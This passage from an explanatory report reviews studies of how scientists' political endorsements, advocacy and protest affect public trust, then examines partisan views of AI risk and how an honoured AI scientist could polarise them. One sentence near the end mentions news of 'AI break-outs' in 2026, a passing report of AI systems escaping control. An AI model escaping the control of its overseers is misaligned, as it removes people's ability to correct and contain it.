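| Belief that Biden would have handled COVID-19 better than Trump in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Only the first four effects on Trump supporters and the first on Biden supporters are statistically significant. The largest is nearly twice the size of the 97% message's effect on people's estimates of scientific agreement about the climate. The endorsement did not change either side's view of the candidates, though the questions covered the same subjects on which *Nature* had compared them.

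Reading about the endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. While the Delta variant of COVID-19 was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 37.1% of those who had not. A loss of trust can therefore reduce the attention people give to a later warning on a different subject.

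Participants also read the message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change, this time attributed to *Nature*. Trump supporters who knew of the journal's endorsement were about as likely to believe in human-caused climate change as those who did not. But most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before, and distrust might matter more for an unfamiliar danger.

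Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had. This suggests that the first group was learning something about the journal, not just reacting to the mention of politics. If so, a scientist known for neutrality would lose more trust from an endorsement than one whom people already consider partisan.

Participants answered the questions straight after reading, so the experiment does not show whether the distrust lasted. They also read about an endorsement that many would otherwise never have heard of, so the experiment does not measure how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) confirmed the strong effect on trust in the journal but found weaker evidence of an effect on trust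 in scientists generally.

*Nature* defended itself in an editorial, arguing that "inaction has costs, too" and saying it intended to speak out again "when the occasion demands it", according to The Washington Times (2023). Zhang's results count against endorsing a candidate to win votes. They cannot settle whether the journal was right to speak, because editors may think they have a duty to criticise a government even if no reader changes sides.

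### Laureates who endorse candidates

Groups of Nobel laureates have endorsed the Democratic candidate in several presidential elections. According to the Biden campaign's September 2020 press release, *Record Number of American Nobel Laureates in Science and Medicine*, 76 supported Barack Obama in 2008, 70 supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 81 supported Biden. The 2020 signatories included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped bring about the pause in recombinant DNA research, and Mario Molina, who had warned about the ozone layer.

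In October 2024, 82 Nobel laureates endorsed Kamala Harris. Axios' *82 Nobel-Prize recipients in science fields endorse Harris* (2024) reports that they praised her support for federal science budgets, independent universities and international collaboration, and warned that Trump would impede the response to climate change. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who asked for limits on their own experiments, the signatories asked for things that would benefit their profession, so a sceptical reader could treat the letter as lobbying.

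Zhang's experiment tested a journal's endorsement, so the effect of a laureates' letter could be smaller or larger. Voters may see a letter from 82 laureates as private opinion, or they may think laureates represent science even more than a journal does. Zhang suggests that distrust of *Nature* may have spread to scientists in general because people see such a famous journal as typical of scientists. Distrust of a famous laureate could spread in the same way.

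### Political posts and credibility

Most scientists express their politics less formally. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) analysed the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

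They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate profiles of invented academics with posts based on real ones, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. The table compares each type of scientist with a politically neutral one.

| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
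| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

These averages combine very different reactions from the two parties. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists and lost some confidence in strongly Republican ones, though less than in Democratic-leaning ones. A partisan scientist can therefore lose credibility on average and divide the audience.

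Scientists may lose press coverage too. When 135 journalists rated similar profiles of scientists, they found Republicans 33% less credible than neutral scientists and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democrats were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones showed a comparable bias in the other direction.

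Senior academics and those at highly ranked institutions were rated more credible, but politics mattered more than any other feature of the profiles. That suggests eminence will not fully protect a partisan scientist's credibility, although seniority is only a rough proxy for a Nobel Prize. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiment found.

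### Advocacy that costs little trust

Scientists can often recommend a policy without losing credibility. In a 2017 study, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes six versions of the post, ranging from a recent finding about carbon dioxide to a call for specific policies. Participants found Wilson as credible when he argued for limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he reported evidence. His credibility fell only slightly when he called for more nuclear power plants.

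One of Kotcher's co-authors pointed out the limits of this result in The Conversation article *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. None of Wilson's statements mentioned a party, and participants considered all of them more scientific than political. Conservatives also found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything.

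Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) used the same invented scientist, Wilson, to compare mild proposals with contested ones in *Controversy matters*. They gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article in which Wilson described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand-washing, and others added a contested one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots.

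Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. But the contested proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26, and the one on climate change made no difference on average. The mild proposals on severe weather and climate change each raised it by almost 0.3. People may trust a scientist more when he recommends a response to a danger as well as describing it. The average for the contested climate proposal could hide a gain among Democrats and a loss among Republicans.

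Public protest is riskier for scientists' credibility. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans rated scientists who attended rallies as slightly less competent than scientists who gave public lectures, but agreed with both equally. A second group of 636 read about a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking trains and another who kept to teaching and research. They rated the credibility of the protester's findings at 6.7 out of 10 and the other's at 8.2. They also trusted the protester's whole field a little less. Each participant in this group rated both scientists, which may have exaggerated the difference.

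Other experiments on protest have found less harm. *Out of the labs and into the streets* compared scientists who joined a climate protest with scientists who only endorsed it, and found no evidence that taking part reduced their credibility. It did not include a scientist who took no side. Thürmer and colleagues also cite a study in which college students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist arrested at a protest. As with Jacob Coxon's resignation, the scientist's personal sacrifice may have made the warning more convincing. But the students leaned left and already sympathised with the cause.

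In April 2017, tens of thousands of people around the world joined the March for Science, which organisers held in response to concerns about how the Trump administration was treating science, according to *What motivates people to defend science*. Thürmer and colleagues report that a survey taken immediately before and after the American rallies found that liberals had become more favourable to scientists and conservatives less so. The survey had no control group, but the short interval left little time for other causes. A poll that reported only the national average could have missed both shifts.

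### Warning about a risk and supporting a party

A scientist who proposes a policy is saying what he thinks would reduce a danger. If he endorses a candidate, opponents have a reason to suspect that he would exaggerate the danger to help his side. Endorsing a candidate also takes him outside his expertise.

In a later summary of his experiment, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang wrote that scientists do not necessarily lose credibility by advocating a policy, but that endorsing a candidate may be "one step too far". Some statements fall between the two. Scientific American reported that in October 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" and said they should not stay in office, but did not endorse Biden. Zhang leaves open whether such criticism would reduce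 trust as much as an endorsement.

A scientist can seem partisan even without recommending anything. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018) studied 808 people who had read versions of Wilson's article that only described a danger. The subject alone sometimes affected how readers judged his politics. Liberals in particular changed their view of his politics when he warned about marijuana, which worries conservatives more than liberals.

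Republicans may also distrust a warning for reasons unrelated to the person giving it. Pew Research Center found that 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in October 2024, compared with 88% of Democrats. The Republican figure had been 85% in April 2020. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

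Rekker (2025), in *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, shows why these kinds of distrust need separating. The survey he used asked 5,306 people in ten European countries about particular scientific claims, research fields, science as a whole, and institutions such as parliaments and courts. Right-wing people trusted science as a whole less than left-wing people did. After he accounted for that general distrust, the two sides were about equally likely to reject claims and fields that conflicted with their politics. People answered the survey only once, so the study cannot prove which kind of distrust caused which.

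### The parties' views on AI

Americans are much more divided by party over trust in scientists than over the risks of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. In it, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The difference between age groups was larger. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57.4% gave that answer, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. The parties did differ in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, as they had in a 2022 survey.

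Worry about AI does not seem to depend on respect for science. Eom and colleagues scored people on their trust in science and their support for giving scientists a say in public decisions. AI was considered very or extremely risky by 52.9% of those with low scores and 48.4% of those with high scores. Many people who would ignore a laureate's warning may already be worried for other reasons.

The parties disagree more about regulation than about risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap was 24 points, compared with less than two points on risk in the Wisconsin survey. Trump was president, so Republicans who gave this answer were criticising their own party's government.

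The Annenberg survey also asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue tested, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. So Democrats and Republicans differ little when they judge AI's danger, but much more when a question names the party leaders.

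Neither survey asked specifically about human extinction. Both predate the news of the AI break-outs and the warnings of September 2026, so they are useful as a baseline for later polls.

### How an honoured scientist could divide the parties

A Nobel Prize could help to divide the public over a danger by making one scientist the best-known voice on it. Television news would then show him with whichever politicians invited him. If most of them were on the left, like Bernie Sanders, who convened Geoffrey Hinton's Senate briefing, viewers might assume the scientist shared their politics even if he had endorsed no one. Republicans would then trust him less and give his warning less weight, while Democrats might give it more.

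The larger effect would probably come from party leaders' responses. Opposing politicians might call the danger a Democratic cause, and their supporters could follow their lead without having any opinion of the scientist. Division over climate change grew this way. The prize would contribute by drawing attention to the scientist early on, so its effect would later be hard to separate from that of the leaders.

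AI may divide the parties less, because Steve Bannon and some Republicans in Congress have backed limits on it. Republican voters can therefore hear the warning from their own side, though Trump's remarks have been mixed.

### Evidence that would show it had happened

The first sign would be a wider gap between the parties, but it would have to be large. If Democrats and Republicans each make up a third of a sample the size of Wisconsin's, chance could easily change the gap by up to about seven points from one survey to the next, so a gap of five points in the next survey would be weak evidence. The surveys would also have to ask the same question, because answers about risk and answers about regulation already differ by more than 20 points.

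Researchers would then need to show that Hinton was responsible. If he was, Republicans' trust in him should fall before their worry about AI does, and both changes should be largest among people who know who he is. Worry should also fall more about the danger he warns about, such as losing control of AI, than about dangers that others publicise, such as job losses. If Republicans who have never heard of him become less worried just as quickly, party leaders are the likelier cause. Trump called fears about AI a hoax two days before Hinton's briefing, so a poll that compared only August with October 2026 could not separate Hinton's effect from Trump's.

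Researchers should also survey the same people each time, so that voters who switch party do not distort the gap between parties. An experiment could test the effect of the prize itself by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying whether it mentions the scientist's Nobel Prize, her endorsement of a candidate, both or neither.

Researchers need to test whether an endorsement divides the parties more when people know about the prize. Detecting such an increase takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of the endorsement alone, because the researchers must compare two differences that are each uncertain.
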